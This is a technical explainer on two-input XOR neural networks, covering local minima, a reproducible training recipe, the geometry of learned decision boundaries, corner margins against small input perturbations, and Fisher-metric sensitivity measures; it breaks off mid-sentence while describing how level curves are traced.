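Rounding on a computer can turn a very small slope into zero. In single precision, σ(a) rounds to exactly 1 once a exceeds about 17, and in double precision once it exceeds about 37. Beyond that point the calculated slope is zero and training gets stuck, even though the exact slope is not zero. This fits what Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers observed, that experiments with higher numerical precision find fewer "local minima".

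*Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) counts exactly sixteen minima for the two-unit network, all of them solutions. It also finds sixteen combinations of step functions that give XOR. Eight produce a band across one diagonal of the square and eight produce a band across the other, since swapping the hidden units or reversing one of them does not change the result. If the weights are drawn uniformly from a fixed range and the units use hard steps, 0.076% of networks compute XOR. OR takes up about 23 times as much of the weight space.

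Adding hidden units does not guarantee an error surface without poor local minima. Researchers had believed that a network with one hidden unit fewer than the number of training points could have none. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, refuted this by finding a region of poor local minima in a network with three hidden units trained on the four XOR points.

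Fukumizu and Amari explained more generally how a smaller network's minimum can cause difficulties in training a larger one. If a hidden unit is copied in a network that can no longer improve, and its outgoing weight v is split between the two copies as λv and (1 − λ)v, the output is the same for every λ and the gradient is zero along the whole line. Depending on the data, the line can contain both local minima and saddle points, or only saddle points. Training with random fluctuations may stay near such a line for a long time before escaping, so the error plateaus and then drops suddenly. In the two-unit XOR network, the proofs rule out local minima at finite weights, so these lines can delay training but not stop it permanently.

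A weight penalty also changes the surface. Mehta and colleagues found that the network with all weights at zero is a local minimum for every penalty they tried. The estimate of S above suggests that this is because, near zero, the penalty grows with the square of the weights, while the improvement in fit involves higher powers and is much smaller. They also warn that earlier studies often used different loss functions, so the surfaces may not be directly comparable. A claim about whether XOR has local minima is meaningful only if it specifies the width, the targets and the penalty.

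### A recipe

The following procedure is small enough to run on a laptop and separates the effect of the training data from the effects of the function and the network width.

1. **Data.** Use inputs from 0 to 1. Prepare the four corners as one training set and 1,000 uniformly random points in the unit square as another. Round each coordinate of the random points to 0 or 1 and label them with XOR, then make a second set of labels with OR.
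2. **Network.** Use one hidden layer of 2 or 8 sigmoid units and one sigmoid output. Draw all weights and biases evenly from −1 to 1, which avoids most of the plateau caused by tiny starting weights. Use double precision, as Zavatone-Veth and colleagues did for XOR and as the notes to Tron and colleagues' code recommend in Ecosyste.ms' *curvnetattack*.
3. **Training.** Minimise cross-entropy by gradient descent on the full training set, with a step size of 0.5, no momentum and no penalty, for 50,000 epochs. Halve the step size if the loss begins to jump.
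4. **Seeds.** Run each of the eight combinations of function, training set and width with 100 random seeds. For a given width, reuse the same starting weights for both functions and both training sets. If 10% of the runs fail, the standard error of that figure is about 3 percentage points.
5. **Records.** Save the loss, the four corner outputs, the output at the centre and all weights every 100 epochs. Note when the network first classifies every corner correctly. For runs on corners, also save the weights when the loss first falls below 0.01, so that networks can be compared at the same loss as well as at the same epoch. For runs on random points, measure the accuracy on 1,000 new points.
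6. **Variations.** Repeat the runs with a penalty of 10⁻⁴, and then with squared error in place of cross-entropy. Change one setting at a time.

Failed runs belong in the results, and you can usually tell what went wrong from the outputs at the corners. The table gives typical cases for XOR trained on the corners, with outputs listed for inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), in that order.

| Outputs | Squared error | Cross-entropy | State of the network |
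|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | has not separated any corner |
| 0, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.48 | has separated only (0,0) |
| 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.35 | cannot tell (1,0) from (1,1) |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | very large | computes OR |

The top and bottom rows have the same squared error, so the loss alone doesn't show whether a network has learned OR or learned nothing.

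## What boundaries do trained XOR networks learn?

A network with two hidden units can separate the XOR corners with either a band of class 1 that contains (0,1) and (1,0) or a band of class 0 that contains (0,0) and (1,1). Wider networks can also learn a cross-shaped boundary. The shape and position of the boundary determine which corners an attacker can flip with the smallest move.

### One trained network in numbers

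Yang and colleagues list the weights of five networks with two hidden units. Their solution #1 comes from gradient descent with a step size of 0.1:

- h₁ = σ(−6.05x₁ − 6.05x₂ + 2.36)
- h₂ = σ(−4.23x₁ − 4.24x₂ + 6.29)
- N = σ(−8.68h₁ + 8.46h₂ − 3.94)

Both hidden units are close to 1 when the inputs are small. As x₁ + x₂ grows, h₁ switches off at about 0.39 and h₂ at about 1.49. The output is high when h₁ is off and h₂ is still on. The table shows the values at the corners and the margins calculated from the weights.

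| Corner | h₁ | h₂ | N | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.914 | 0.998 | 0.031 | 0.27 |
| (0,1) | 0.024 | 0.886 | 0.966 | 0.37 |
| (1,0) | 0.024 | 0.887 | 0.966 | 0.37 |
| (1,1) | 0.000 | 0.102 | 0.044 | 0.34 |

To find the boundary, set the output unit's weighted sum to zero. The two incoming weights of each hidden unit are almost equal, so the output depends almost entirely on s = x₁ + x₂, and the equation has two solutions:

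- Where s is small, h₂ is about 0.99. The sum is then zero when h₁ is about 0.51, which happens at s = 0.38.
- Where s is large, h₁ is about 0.001. The sum is then zero when h₂ is about 0.47, which happens at s = 1.52.

The boundary therefore consists of two nearly parallel lines, slightly further apart than the lines on which the hidden units equal 0.5. The distance from a corner to one of these lines is the difference in s divided by √2. For (0,0) this gives 0.382/√2 = 0.27, and for (1,1) it gives (2 − 1.517)/√2 = 0.34. The other two corners are closer to the upper line than to the lower one, at a distance of 0.517/√2 = 0.37.

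The best possible band has a margin of 0.354 at every corner, and the cross has 0.5. Solution #1's smallest margin is 0.27, at (0,0), which is about three quarters of the best band's margin. An attacker who can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.3 can change the network's classification of (0,0) but of no other corner.

The margins of 0.37 hold only if inputs may leave the unit square. Starting from (0,1), the nearest boundary point is at about (0.26, 1.26), where x₂ is greater than 1. If both inputs have to stay between 0 and 1, the attacker must move 0.52 along the top edge. This restriction doesn't change the margins at (0,0) and (1,1), because their nearest boundary points are inside the square.

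A confident output doesn't imply a large margin. The network's error is smallest at (0,0), yet that corner is the easiest to attack. Training on the corners doesn't fix this. If the bias of the first hidden unit increases from 2.36 to 3.05, the lower line moves to s = 0.5 and the smallest margin rises from 0.27 to 0.34. But the squared error also rises, from 0.00131 to 0.00145, because the outputs at (0,1) and (1,0) become slightly less accurate. From there, gradient descent on this bias alone would move the line back towards (0,0).

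### The band along the other diagonal

Solution #2 has a different arrangement:

- h₁ = σ(−6.20x₁ + 5.64x₂ − 3.78)
- h₂ = σ(5.91x₁ − 5.96x₂ − 3.63)
- N = σ(8.53h₁ + 8.65h₂ − 3.68)

Here h₁ is active only near (0,1) and h₂ only near (1,0), and the output is high when either is active. Class 0 forms a band along the diagonal x₁ = x₂.

| Corner | h₁ | h₂ | N | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.40 |
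| (0,1) | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.976 | 0.26 |
| (1,0) | 0.000 | 0.907 | 0.985 | 0.31 |
| (1,1) | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.40 |

The smallest margin is about the same as in solution #1, but it is now at (0,1), and the same budget of 0.3 flips only that corner. Two networks with the same truth table can therefore be vulnerable at different corners.

A mirror image turns one arrangement into the other. Replacing x₁ with 1 − x₁ reflects the square from left to right. It also turns XOR into its opposite, because flipping one input flips the answer, so the output has to be reversed as well. If N(x₁, x₂) solves XOR, then so does 1 − N(1 − x₁, x₂). To make this change in the weights, add each hidden unit's x₁ weight to its bias, reverse the sign of that weight, and reverse the signs of all the output unit's weights and its bias. Solution #1 becomes

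- h₁ = σ(6.05x₁ − 6.05x₂ − 3.69)
- h₂ = σ(4.23x₁ − 4.24x₂ + 2.06)
- N = σ(8.68h₁ − 8.46h₂ + 3.94)

The result is a band of class 0 between the lines x₁ − x₂ = 0.62 and x₂ − x₁ = 0.52. The corner closest to the boundary is now (1,0), at a distance of 0.27, followed by (0,1) at 0.34 and the two class 0 corners at 0.37.

The two arrangements classify the corners equally well, but one is more common among random weights. Bland gives the share of the weight space that each hard-step solution takes up. Those shares add up to twice as much space for the eight solutions with a band of class 0 as for the eight with a band of class 1. The difference comes from coding the inputs as 0 and 1. With that coding, units that separate (1,1) from the other corners take up half as much weight space as units that separate any other single corner, and every band of class 1 needs such a unit. With inputs of −1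 and +1, both arrangements would occupy the same space because the mirror image only changes the signs of weights.

Starting weights can matter more than this difference. Yang and colleagues started solution #1 with all parameters between 0 and 0.1, so each hidden unit's two incoming weights were nearly equal. If the two weights are exactly equal in every hidden unit, training on all four corners at once gives both the same update, because swapping the inputs leaves XOR unchanged. The weights then stay equal, so the output depends only on x₁ + x₂, and the only possible solution is a band of class 1. The nearly equal starting weights probably help explain why the run ended in a band.

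The published weights are worth checking against the truth table before reuse. As printed, solution #3 computes OR and solution #4 gives class 0 at every corner. Swapping the second and third columns, w₁₂ and w₂₁, makes both compute XOR with a band of class 0, and their smallest margins are then about 0.31 and 0.33, respectively. Solution #5 computes XOR in either order, but its smallest margin is 0.16 as printed and 0.31 after the swap, so its geometry is uncertain.

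The arrangements also differ in their hidden values. Solution #1 maps (0,1) and (1,0) to almost the same pair of hidden values, while solution #2 does this to (0,0) and (1,1). Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, found a similar split with ReLU units. Using gradient descent from random starting weights, they found six distinct two-unit networks that solve XOR. These networks fall into two families that compute different functions. For each network, they measured how similar the hidden values are for each pair of inputs. These patterns of similarity were almost uncorrelated between the two families.

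They also showed that wider networks can compute exactly the same function with almost uncorrelated patterns of hidden values. One way is to add a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero, which changes the hidden values but not the output. Such networks have the same boundary and margins, so you can't reliably tell how easy a network is to attack from its hidden values alone.

### Why two hidden units can't make a cross

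The cross has the widest margins, but a network with two hidden units can't produce it. Where two boundary lines cross, the gradient of the output must be zero. The output stays constant along the boundary, and a nonzero gradient would allow that in only one direction through the point.

With two hidden units, the gradient of the output unit's weighted sum is

v₁h₁(1 − h₁)w₁ + v₂h₂(1 − h₂)w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the pairs of incoming weights, treated as arrows in the input plane, and v₁ and v₂ are the outgoing weights. The numbers in front of the arrows are never zero if v₁ and v₂ are not zero. Two arrows that point along different lines can't cancel, so in that case the gradient is never zero and the boundary never crosses itself. If the arrows are parallel, the output changes in only one direction and the boundary consists of parallel lines.

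When the arrows are not parallel, the boundary is one continuous curve, even if it looks like two lines inside the square. In solution #2, the two sides of the band join in a bend near (−8, −8). In solution #1, the arrows are so nearly parallel that the two sides meet hundreds of units away, going by the printed weights.

### Four units make an exact cross

A crossing needs at least three hidden units, and four are enough for an exact cross. One way to build it is to combine the two kinds of band, giving each corner its own hidden unit:

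- h₁ = σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 15), active near (1,1)
- h₂ = σ(−10x₁ − 10x₂ + 5), active near (0,0)
- h₃ = σ(10x₁ − 10x₂ − 5), active near (1,0)
- h₄ = σ(−10x₁ + 10x₂ − 5), active near (0,1)
- N = σ(−4h₁ − 4h₂ + 4h₃ + 4h₄)

The output N is 0.02 at the corners with label 0 and 0.98 at those with label 1. On the line x₁ = 0.5, h₁ equals h₄ and h₂ equals h₃, so the weighted sum is zero and N is 0.5. On x₂ = 0.5, h₁ equals h₃ and h₂ equals h₄, so N is again 0.5. N is not 0.5 anywhere else, so the boundary is exactly the cross formed by these two lines, and every margin is 0.5. This network's outputs at the corners are about as close to 0 and 1 as those of solution #2, but its smallest margin is almost twice as large.

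The boundary lines cross only if the output at the central point is exactly 0.5. Adding 0.1 to the output unit's bias puts the centre in class 1 and splits the cross into two separate curves, but at the edges of the square these curves are only about 0.005 from the original lines. Connecting one pair of opposite corners through the centre rather than the other therefore changes the class of points near the centre but hardly affects the corner margins.

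The eight-unit XOR network of Tron and colleagues, trained on random points throughout the square, probably has a boundary of this kind. It has a singular point, where the gradient is zero, close to (0.5, 0.5), and they describe the region around the centre as very close to the decision boundaries. Together, these observations fit a cross or two curves that almost touch. The singular point alone would not be enough evidence, since a wide network could have one in the middle of a band, far from any boundary.

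Wider networks have enough hidden units for this shape. In *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2023), a later version of the study by Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, sigmoid networks with 10 to 500 hidden units also reached the XOR boundary in fewer epochs as their width increased. In the hand-made cross, the incoming weights point in two pairs of opposite directions. The weights of the 400 hidden units in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* approached the same pattern during training.

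### Mapping all the solutions

A few training runs can't show how many different solutions exist. Mehta and colleagues tried to find nearly all the minima of the XOR loss, using methods that chemists developed to find stable arrangements of atoms. They penalised all weights and biases, because without a large enough penalty the loss has flat regions where minima are not isolated points and are hard to count.

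To find minima, the programs repeatedly changed the weights at random and then reduced the loss until they reached the nearest minimum. They continued from either the new minimum or the old one, depending on the change in loss. To find routes between two minima, they placed a chain of intermediate networks between them and refined the chain's highest points into saddle points with just one downhill direction. They then followed the slope down both sides of each saddle point to see which minima it connected. This needed high numerical precision, since the loss at one saddle point differed from that at a neighbouring minimum by only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹.

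Minima with the same loss counted as one, which removes copies that differ only in the order of the hidden units or the signs of their weights. Even so, the number of minima rose rapidly with the number of hidden units, and the number of saddle points rose faster. At the smallest penalty, 10⁻⁶, networks with one or two hidden units had some minima that failed to fit the data. With three to six units, every minimum except the one with all weights at zero classified the four corners correctly. The differences in loss between minima also became much smaller, and the plot for three units needed a scale 5,000 times finer than the plot for two.

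A larger penalty left fewer minima. With six hidden units and a penalty of 10⁻², there were two besides the zero solution. One uses all six units, and the other uses three, with the remaining units' weights zero to within 10⁻¹⁰. At penalties from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, some minima had one or two inactive units, and at 10⁻⁶ all units were active. The paper concludes that a minimum with exactly three active units exists for every width above three, but for six units it reports such a minimum only at a penalty of 10⁻².

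A unit can stay inactive for much the same reason that the all-zero network is a minimum. When a unit's weights move slightly away from zero, the fit improves only in proportion to the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, while the penalty grows with the sum of their squares. If the penalty is large enough, every small change raises the loss.

Two active units are enough to compute XOR, but in the wider networks this solution was always a saddle point. It had one downhill direction for each inactive unit, so switching on any of them would lower the loss. Training needed at least three active units to reach a minimum, though this result depends on the penalty and the loss function.

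### Are sparser networks harder to attack?

Mehta and colleagues also plotted the outputs of selected six-unit networks for inputs from −0.5 to 1.5 and compared these outputs with the labels they considered ideal, which are 0 where |x₁ − x₂| is at most 0.5 and 1 elsewhere. They concluded that sparser networks, those with more inactive units, are more robust, although some robust networks are not sparse. In the plots, the sparser networks gave class 0 around the diagonal x₁ = x₂, while other networks had what Mehta and colleagues call undesired regions of class 1 around the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1. They judged robustness from these plots, without running attacks or measuring margins.

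These two patterns resemble the two kinds of band, and one of them is closer to the ideal labels. The table compares three boundaries with equal margins at all four corners. The last column shows how much of the plotted area each one labels differently from the ideal.

| Boundary | Margin at every corner | Area that differs from the ideal labels |
|---|---|---|
| band of class 0, edges at \|x₁ − x₂\| = 0.5 | 0.354 | 0% |
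| cross, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| band of class 1, edges at x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.354 | 37.5% |

The two bands are mirror images and equally hard to attack from the corners, but the band of class 0 matches the ideal labels perfectly and the band of class 1 has the worst score in the table. The cross has the largest margins but scores worse than the band of class 0. So an undesired region of class 1 in these pictures is not evidence of a small corner margin.

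The penalty may also explain why sparsity and the position of the band go together. Suppose two tanh units have incoming weights of size w. For the band of class 0 in the table, both hidden biases have size 0.5w, and their squares sum to 0.5w². For the band of class 1, the biases have sizes 0.5w and 1.5w, and their squares sum to 2.5w². A penalty that includes biases therefore favours the band of class 0, and a large penalty also switches units off. Sparser networks could match the ideal labels more often for this reason, without having larger margins.

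Measuring the four corner margins at every minimum would be a direct test. Mirroring a sparse network moves its margins to other corners without changing their sizes or the number of active units, so a comparison of margins would not depend on which diagonal the band follows.

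## How is sensitivity measured at each point of the input plane?

Sensitivity at a point is how fast the output changes when the input moves slightly from there. Calculating it requires only the network's weights, while finding a corner's margin also requires locating the boundary. The simplest measure is the length of the input gradient. Tron and colleagues use the Fisher metric, which also accounts for how close the output is to 0 or 1. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measure the change in the hidden layer instead of the output.

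### From the gradient to the Fisher metric

The input gradient is a row, J = (g₁, g₂), and a small move v changes the output by about Jv. How much a given change matters can depend on the output's starting value. If the output p is the probability of class 1, a change from 0.50 to 0.51 makes little difference, while a change from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles that probability.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence takes this into account. For an output that changes from p to q, it is

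D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If a label is drawn at random, with probability p for class 1, the divergence D(p‖q) is the average logarithm of the ratio of the label's probability before the change to its probability after. The divergence is 0.0002 when the probability of class 1 changes from 0.50 to 0.51, and 0.0031, about sixteen times as much, when it changes from 0.01 to 0.02. The divergence isn't a true distance, because D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) generally differ.

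For a small change, set q = p + δ and expand the logarithms. The terms in δ cancel, and the terms in δ² give

D ≈ δ²/(2p(1 − p))

The factor 1/(p(1 − p)) is the Fisher information of p. Statisticians define it as the average squared rate at which the logarithm of a label's probability changes with p. That rate is 1/p for label 1, which has probability p, and −1/(1 − p) for label 0, which has probability 1 − p. The average of the squares is

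p · 1/p² + (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p)² = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p))

The last step is to replace the output change δ with the input move that causes it. Since δ is about Jv, the divergence becomes

D ≈ ½ vᵀGv, with G = JᵀJ/(p(1 − p))

G is a 2 × 2 matrix, and vᵀGv is short for (Jv)²/(p(1 − p)). Mathematicians call G the pullback of the Fisher information because it carries a measure of change at the output back to the inputs. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, derived the same approximation for classifiers with any number of classes, and Tron and colleagues applied it to XOR.

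In most work on neural networks, the Fisher information matrix uses slopes with respect to the weights. To avoid confusion, *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) calls the version for inputs the local data matrix, and Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Manifold Learning*, call it the data information matrix. Both versions average over the network's own probabilities, so G needs no correct labels and can be calculated between the corners without defining XOR there.

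### Only one direction matters

An eigenvector of G is a direction that G only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor. With a single output, G has at most one eigenvalue that isn't zero. The reason is that Gv equals Jᵀ multiplied by the number Jv/(p(1 − p)), so the result always points along the gradient. If v itself lies along the gradient, it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue

λ = (g₁² + g₂²)/(p(1 − p))

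If v is at right angles to the gradient, Jv is zero and so is the eigenvalue. G therefore has rank one wherever the gradient isn't zero. At a singular point, every entry of G is zero.

A small move of Euclidean length ε along the gradient produces a divergence of about ½λε². G assigns the same sensitivity to v and −v, so an attacker who follows this eigenvector still has to choose the sign that makes the current class less likely. A move at right angles to the gradient leaves the output unchanged only to first order. Keeping the output exactly constant requires following the level curve, which may bend.

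The rank of G is less than the number of classes. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and at least one gradient depends on the others. This leaves at most one sensitive direction out of two for two classes, and at most nine out of 784 for ten classes of handwritten digits. Novelli and colleagues call the remaining directions noise directions, because an image that moves along them gets noisier while the classifier still predicts the original class.

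### Why saturation makes G small

Let z be the output unit's weighted sum, so that p = σ(z). The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which means that J is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z. Substituting this into G cancels one of the two factors:

G = p(1 − p) ∇z∇zᵀ, and λ = p(1 − p)‖∇z‖²

G is small where the network is very confident, unless z changes very steeply there. The denominator in the first formula for G goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, but the squared slopes shrink faster. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 on the boundary, 0.03 at an output of 0.03 and 0.001 at an output of 0.001.

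The second formula is also numerically safer, because the first divides zero by zero once p rounds to exactly 1. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (Tron, Fioresi and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same problem for many classes and avoids it by working with the scores that enter the softmax.

For many classes, *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) writes the gradient of each class's log probability as the gradient of that class's score minus the average score gradient. G is then the covariance of the score gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. With two softmax outputs, G reduces to the formula above.

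### The values for one trained network

Solution #1 of Yang and colleagues, the two-unit network whose margins appear above, gives concrete numbers. The gradient of its weighted sum is

∇z = −8.68 h₁(1 − h₁)(−6.05, −6.05) + 8.46 h₂(1 − h₂)(−4.23, −4.24)

At (0,0), h₁ is 0.914 and h₂ is 0.998, so the slopes h(1 − h) are 0.0788 and 0.0018. This gives ∇z ≈ (4.07, 4.07) and ‖∇z‖² ≈ 33.2. The output p is 0.0315, so p(1 − p) is 0.0305 and λ is 0.0305 × 33.2 ≈ 1.01. All four entries of G are about 0.51. The sensitive direction is the diagonal towards (1,1), and a small move along (1, −1) has no first-order effect on the output.

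| Place | p | ‖∇z‖ | λ | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.031 | 5.76 | 1.01 | 0.27 |
| (0,1) | 0.966 | 3.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| (1,0) | 0.966 | 3.32 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| (1,1) | 0.044 | 4.62 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| first boundary, x₁ + x₂ = 0.38 | 0.5 | 18.1 | 82 | 0 |
| middle of the band, x₁ + x₂ = 0.88 | 0.970 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.35 |
| second boundary, x₁ + x₂ = 1.52 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 39 | 0 |

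The eigenvalue λ is about eighty times as large on the first boundary as at (0,0). It drops below one millionth along a line inside the band of class 1, where the output stops rising and starts to fall. The gradient is never exactly zero there, because the printed weights of the two hidden units are not quite parallel.

The size of the contrast depends on the measure. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) describes robustness to input changes by the squared change in a network's linear output, averaged over inputs. For the XOR network, the linear output is z. The table compares this measure at single points with the Fisher metric and with the squared change in p.

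| Measure | Largest eigenvalue | At (0,0) | On the first boundary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| change in z | ‖∇z‖² | 33 | 327 | 10 |
| Fisher metric | p(1 − p)‖∇z‖² | 1.01 | 82 | 81 |
| change in p | p²(1 − p)²‖∇z‖² | 0.031 | 20 | 660 |

All three give the same sensitive direction at every point. They differ in how strongly saturation reduces the values away from the boundary.

### A small value does not mean a large margin

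Zhao and colleagues interpret a larger eigenvalue as greater vulnerability at that input, and *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) proposes the largest eigenvalue as a measure of a model's robustness. The ranking of the corners in solution #1 fits this idea, since (0,0) has the largest eigenvalue and the smallest margin. The point (0.44, 0.44) in the middle of the band doesn't fit, because its eigenvalue is practically zero even though it is slightly closer to the boundary than (0,1), where λ is 0.37.

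The approximation behind G holds only for small moves. The table shows how quickly it fails on the straight path from (0,0) to the nearest boundary point.

| Length of move | Estimate ½λε² | Actual divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000051 | 0.000055 |
| 0.05 | 0.0013 | 0.0020 |
| 0.27 (boundary) | 0.037 | 0.55 |

By the time the move reaches the boundary, the estimate is fifteen times too small. The corner lies on a flat part of the output, and the slope there can't be used to tell how close the steep part is.

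Longer training can also change the corner values without changing the margins. Doubling the output unit's weights and bias leaves the boundary in place, but λ falls from 1.01 to 0.14 at (0,0) and rises from 82 to 327 on the first boundary. As the output unit is scaled up, a corner's eigenvalue rises and then falls, peaking where the output is about 0.92 or 0.08. A well-trained network is usually past that peak, so further growth of the output weights makes its corners look less sensitive.

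Dividing |z| by ‖∇z‖ removes the effect of this scaling, because doubling the output weights and bias doubles both numbers. The ratio estimates the distance to the boundary as if z changed at a constant rate. But for solution #1, the estimates are 0.59 at (0,0), 0.67 at (1,1) and about 1.0 at the other two corners, roughly two to three times the true margins. They are too large because the hidden units are saturated too, so ∇z is small at the corners and grows on the way to the boundary.

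A larger experiment shows that small gradients can be misleading. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained digit classifiers with a penalty that pushed their units into saturation. The Fisher metric was nearly flat between images of different classes, with sharp peaks where the predicted class changed. Under the fast gradient sign method, their saturated sigmoid network classified 94% of images correctly, while an ordinary one classified none. Nayebi and Ganguli argued that the flatness probably protected the network.

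Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a similar network that was 96.6% accurate under the same attack. But the computed gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images, so the attack hadn't changed them. When they calculated the gradient with less steep sigmoids and used the resulting attack on their unmodified network, its accuracy fell to 1.7%. They didn't have the code for the earlier networks and couldn't be certain that those would fail in the same way, but in their own network, decision boundaries were close to the images and the small gradients had kept the first attack from finding them.

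### What the metric can prove about margins

The Fisher metric does constrain the margin if one follows it along a whole path. Define the Fisher length of a small move as √(vᵀGv), and add up these lengths along the path. If the output rises steadily from p to q, the total is

2 arcsin √q − 2 arcsin √p

Along any path from (0,0) to the boundary of solution #1, the output rises from 0.031 to 0.5, and the integral of √λ is at least 1.21. The straight path is 0.27 long, so √λ must average about 4.5 along it, starting at 1.0 and reaching 9.0 at the boundary. If √λ never exceeds 9.0 near the corner, no path shorter than 1.21/9.0 ≈ 0.13 can reach the boundary. This guarantee is correct, but it is only half the true margin of 0.27, and it depends on the largest value of √λ in the neighbourhood instead of the value at the corner.

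The same calculation shows why every network that solves XOR must be sensitive somewhere. Solution #1 outputs 0.031 at (0,0) and 0.966 at (0,1), and these two points are 1 apart in the input plane. The Fisher length between the outputs is 2.41, so λ must be at least 2.41² ≈ 5.8 somewhere on that side of the square. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues argue more generally that if a network classifies its points correctly, a metric taken from its output must, in a sense, magnify the area near the boundary. They study the hidden layer, where correct classification doesn't guarantee this magnification.

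### The metric of the hidden layer

The hidden-layer metric measures how far the list of hidden values moves when the input moves. For n sigmoid units, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues define it as

g = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ² wⱼwⱼᵀ, with sⱼ = hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)

where wⱼ is the pair of incoming weights of unit j. The quantity vᵀgv is then the average squared change in a hidden value, and the factor 1/n makes networks of different widths comparable. The output weights do not appear, so doubling them leaves g unchanged.

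The hidden-layer metric can detect changes that cancel at the output. In the middle of solution #1's band, a move away from (0,0) lowers h₁ by about 0.39 per unit of distance and h₂ by about 0.40. The outgoing weights have opposite signs, so the change in h₁ raises z by 3.4 per unit of distance and the change in h₂ lowers it by the same amount. So the Fisher metric is almost zero there, but the hidden-layer metric is not.

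Unlike G, g has rank two if at least two hidden units have incoming weights that point along different lines. It then stretches or shrinks areas as well as lengths. The volume element √det g is the factor by which it does so. A small patch of the input plane with area A becomes a patch with area A√det g among the hidden values, after each value is divided by √n. For two inputs,

det g = (1/n²) Σ (wⱼ₁wₖ₂ − wⱼ₂wₖ₁)² sⱼ²sₖ²

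where the sum runs over all pairs of hidden units. A pair contributes only if its weights are not parallel and both units are still changing. The same quantity for G would be useless here, because a rank-one matrix has determinant zero everywhere.

Two hidden units form only one pair, so √det g = ½|w₁₁w₂₂ − w₁₂w₂₁|s₁s₂. The difference of products is about 0.06 for solution #1 and 3.62 for solution #2, so solution #1 maps the plane almost onto a curve. Solution #2's band runs along the other diagonal. The printed weights for solution #1 have only two decimals, and rounding alone could account for the 0.06.

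With two hidden units, g also has no intrinsic curvature. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show that curvature needs at least three hidden units, because two only give each point of the plane a new pair of coordinates, (h₁, h₂). The level curves of the output can still bend, since this doesn't require g to be curved.

In such a small network, the volume element doesn't have to be largest at the decision boundary. For solution #2, the metric scales lengths by a factor of at most 0.18 at the centre of the square and at most 1.45 at the boundary point (0.18, 0.82), but the volume element falls from 0.00074 to 0.00026. At that boundary point, the hidden unit that detects (0,1) is changing quickly while the other hidden unit is almost off, so the hidden values change a lot in one direction and hardly at all in the other. A small volume element doesn't protect the network, because an attacker needs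 only one sensitive direction.

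## What do maps of the input plane show?

Researchers draw several kinds of map of these networks. Most start with a calculation at each point on a grid in the input plane. The last column of the table gives the effect of doubling the output unit's weights and bias, which makes the network more confident without changing any of its decisions.

| Map | Calculation | Does doubling change it? |
|---|---|---|
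| output heat map | N(x) | yes |
| boundary contour | points where N(x) = 0.5 | no |
| level curves | paths at right angles to the gradient | no |
| curvature map | how sharply the level curves or the transverse curves bend | no |
| volume element | √det g, the factor by which the hidden layer enlarges small areas | no |

### The output and its boundary

A heat map colours each grid point according to N(x). It shows how confident the network is at each corner and which opposite corners it joins. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) has heat maps of XOR networks with two hidden ReLU units. These networks join two regions that should be separate into a stripe, so they misclassify some points outside the area of the training data. For example, a network that assigns class 1 only between x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 assigns class 0 to the point (0,2), although the nearest corner, (0,1), has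 label 1. These errors are visible only if the map extends beyond the edges of the square.

Heat maps also hide differences between very confident outputs. With 256 colours, 0.001 and 0.003 look the same, although the second is three times the first. Plotting the output unit's weighted sum z instead of N makes such differences visible.

To draw the boundary contour, plotting software finds neighbouring grid points on opposite sides of 0.5 and estimates where the boundary passes between them. It's better to use z than N here too. Suppose N is 0.01 at one point and 0.6 at the next. A straight-line estimate from N puts the boundary 83% of the way from the first point to the second. The values of z are −4.60 and 0.41, which put it 92% of the way, and this is correct if z changes at a constant rate between the points. One can then measure the margins on the contour map if both axes have the same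 scale.

A coarse grid can't show whether two boundary lines cross. In the hand-made network with four hidden units and a cross-shaped boundary, adding 0.001 to the output bias splits the cross into two curves that are 0.028 apart at their closest. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues use a 40 by 40 grid whose spacing corresponds to 0.038 on the unit square, so the gap would fit inside one grid cell. It is more reliable to calculate z at the point near the centre where the gradient is zero. If z is positive there, class 1 connects through the centre; if it is negative, class 0 does; and if it is zero, the lines cross.

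### Tracing level curves

The output doesn't change along a level curve, so the curve must always run at right angles to the gradient (g₁, g₂). Tron and colleagues trace it by solving

γ′(t) = (g₂, −g₁)

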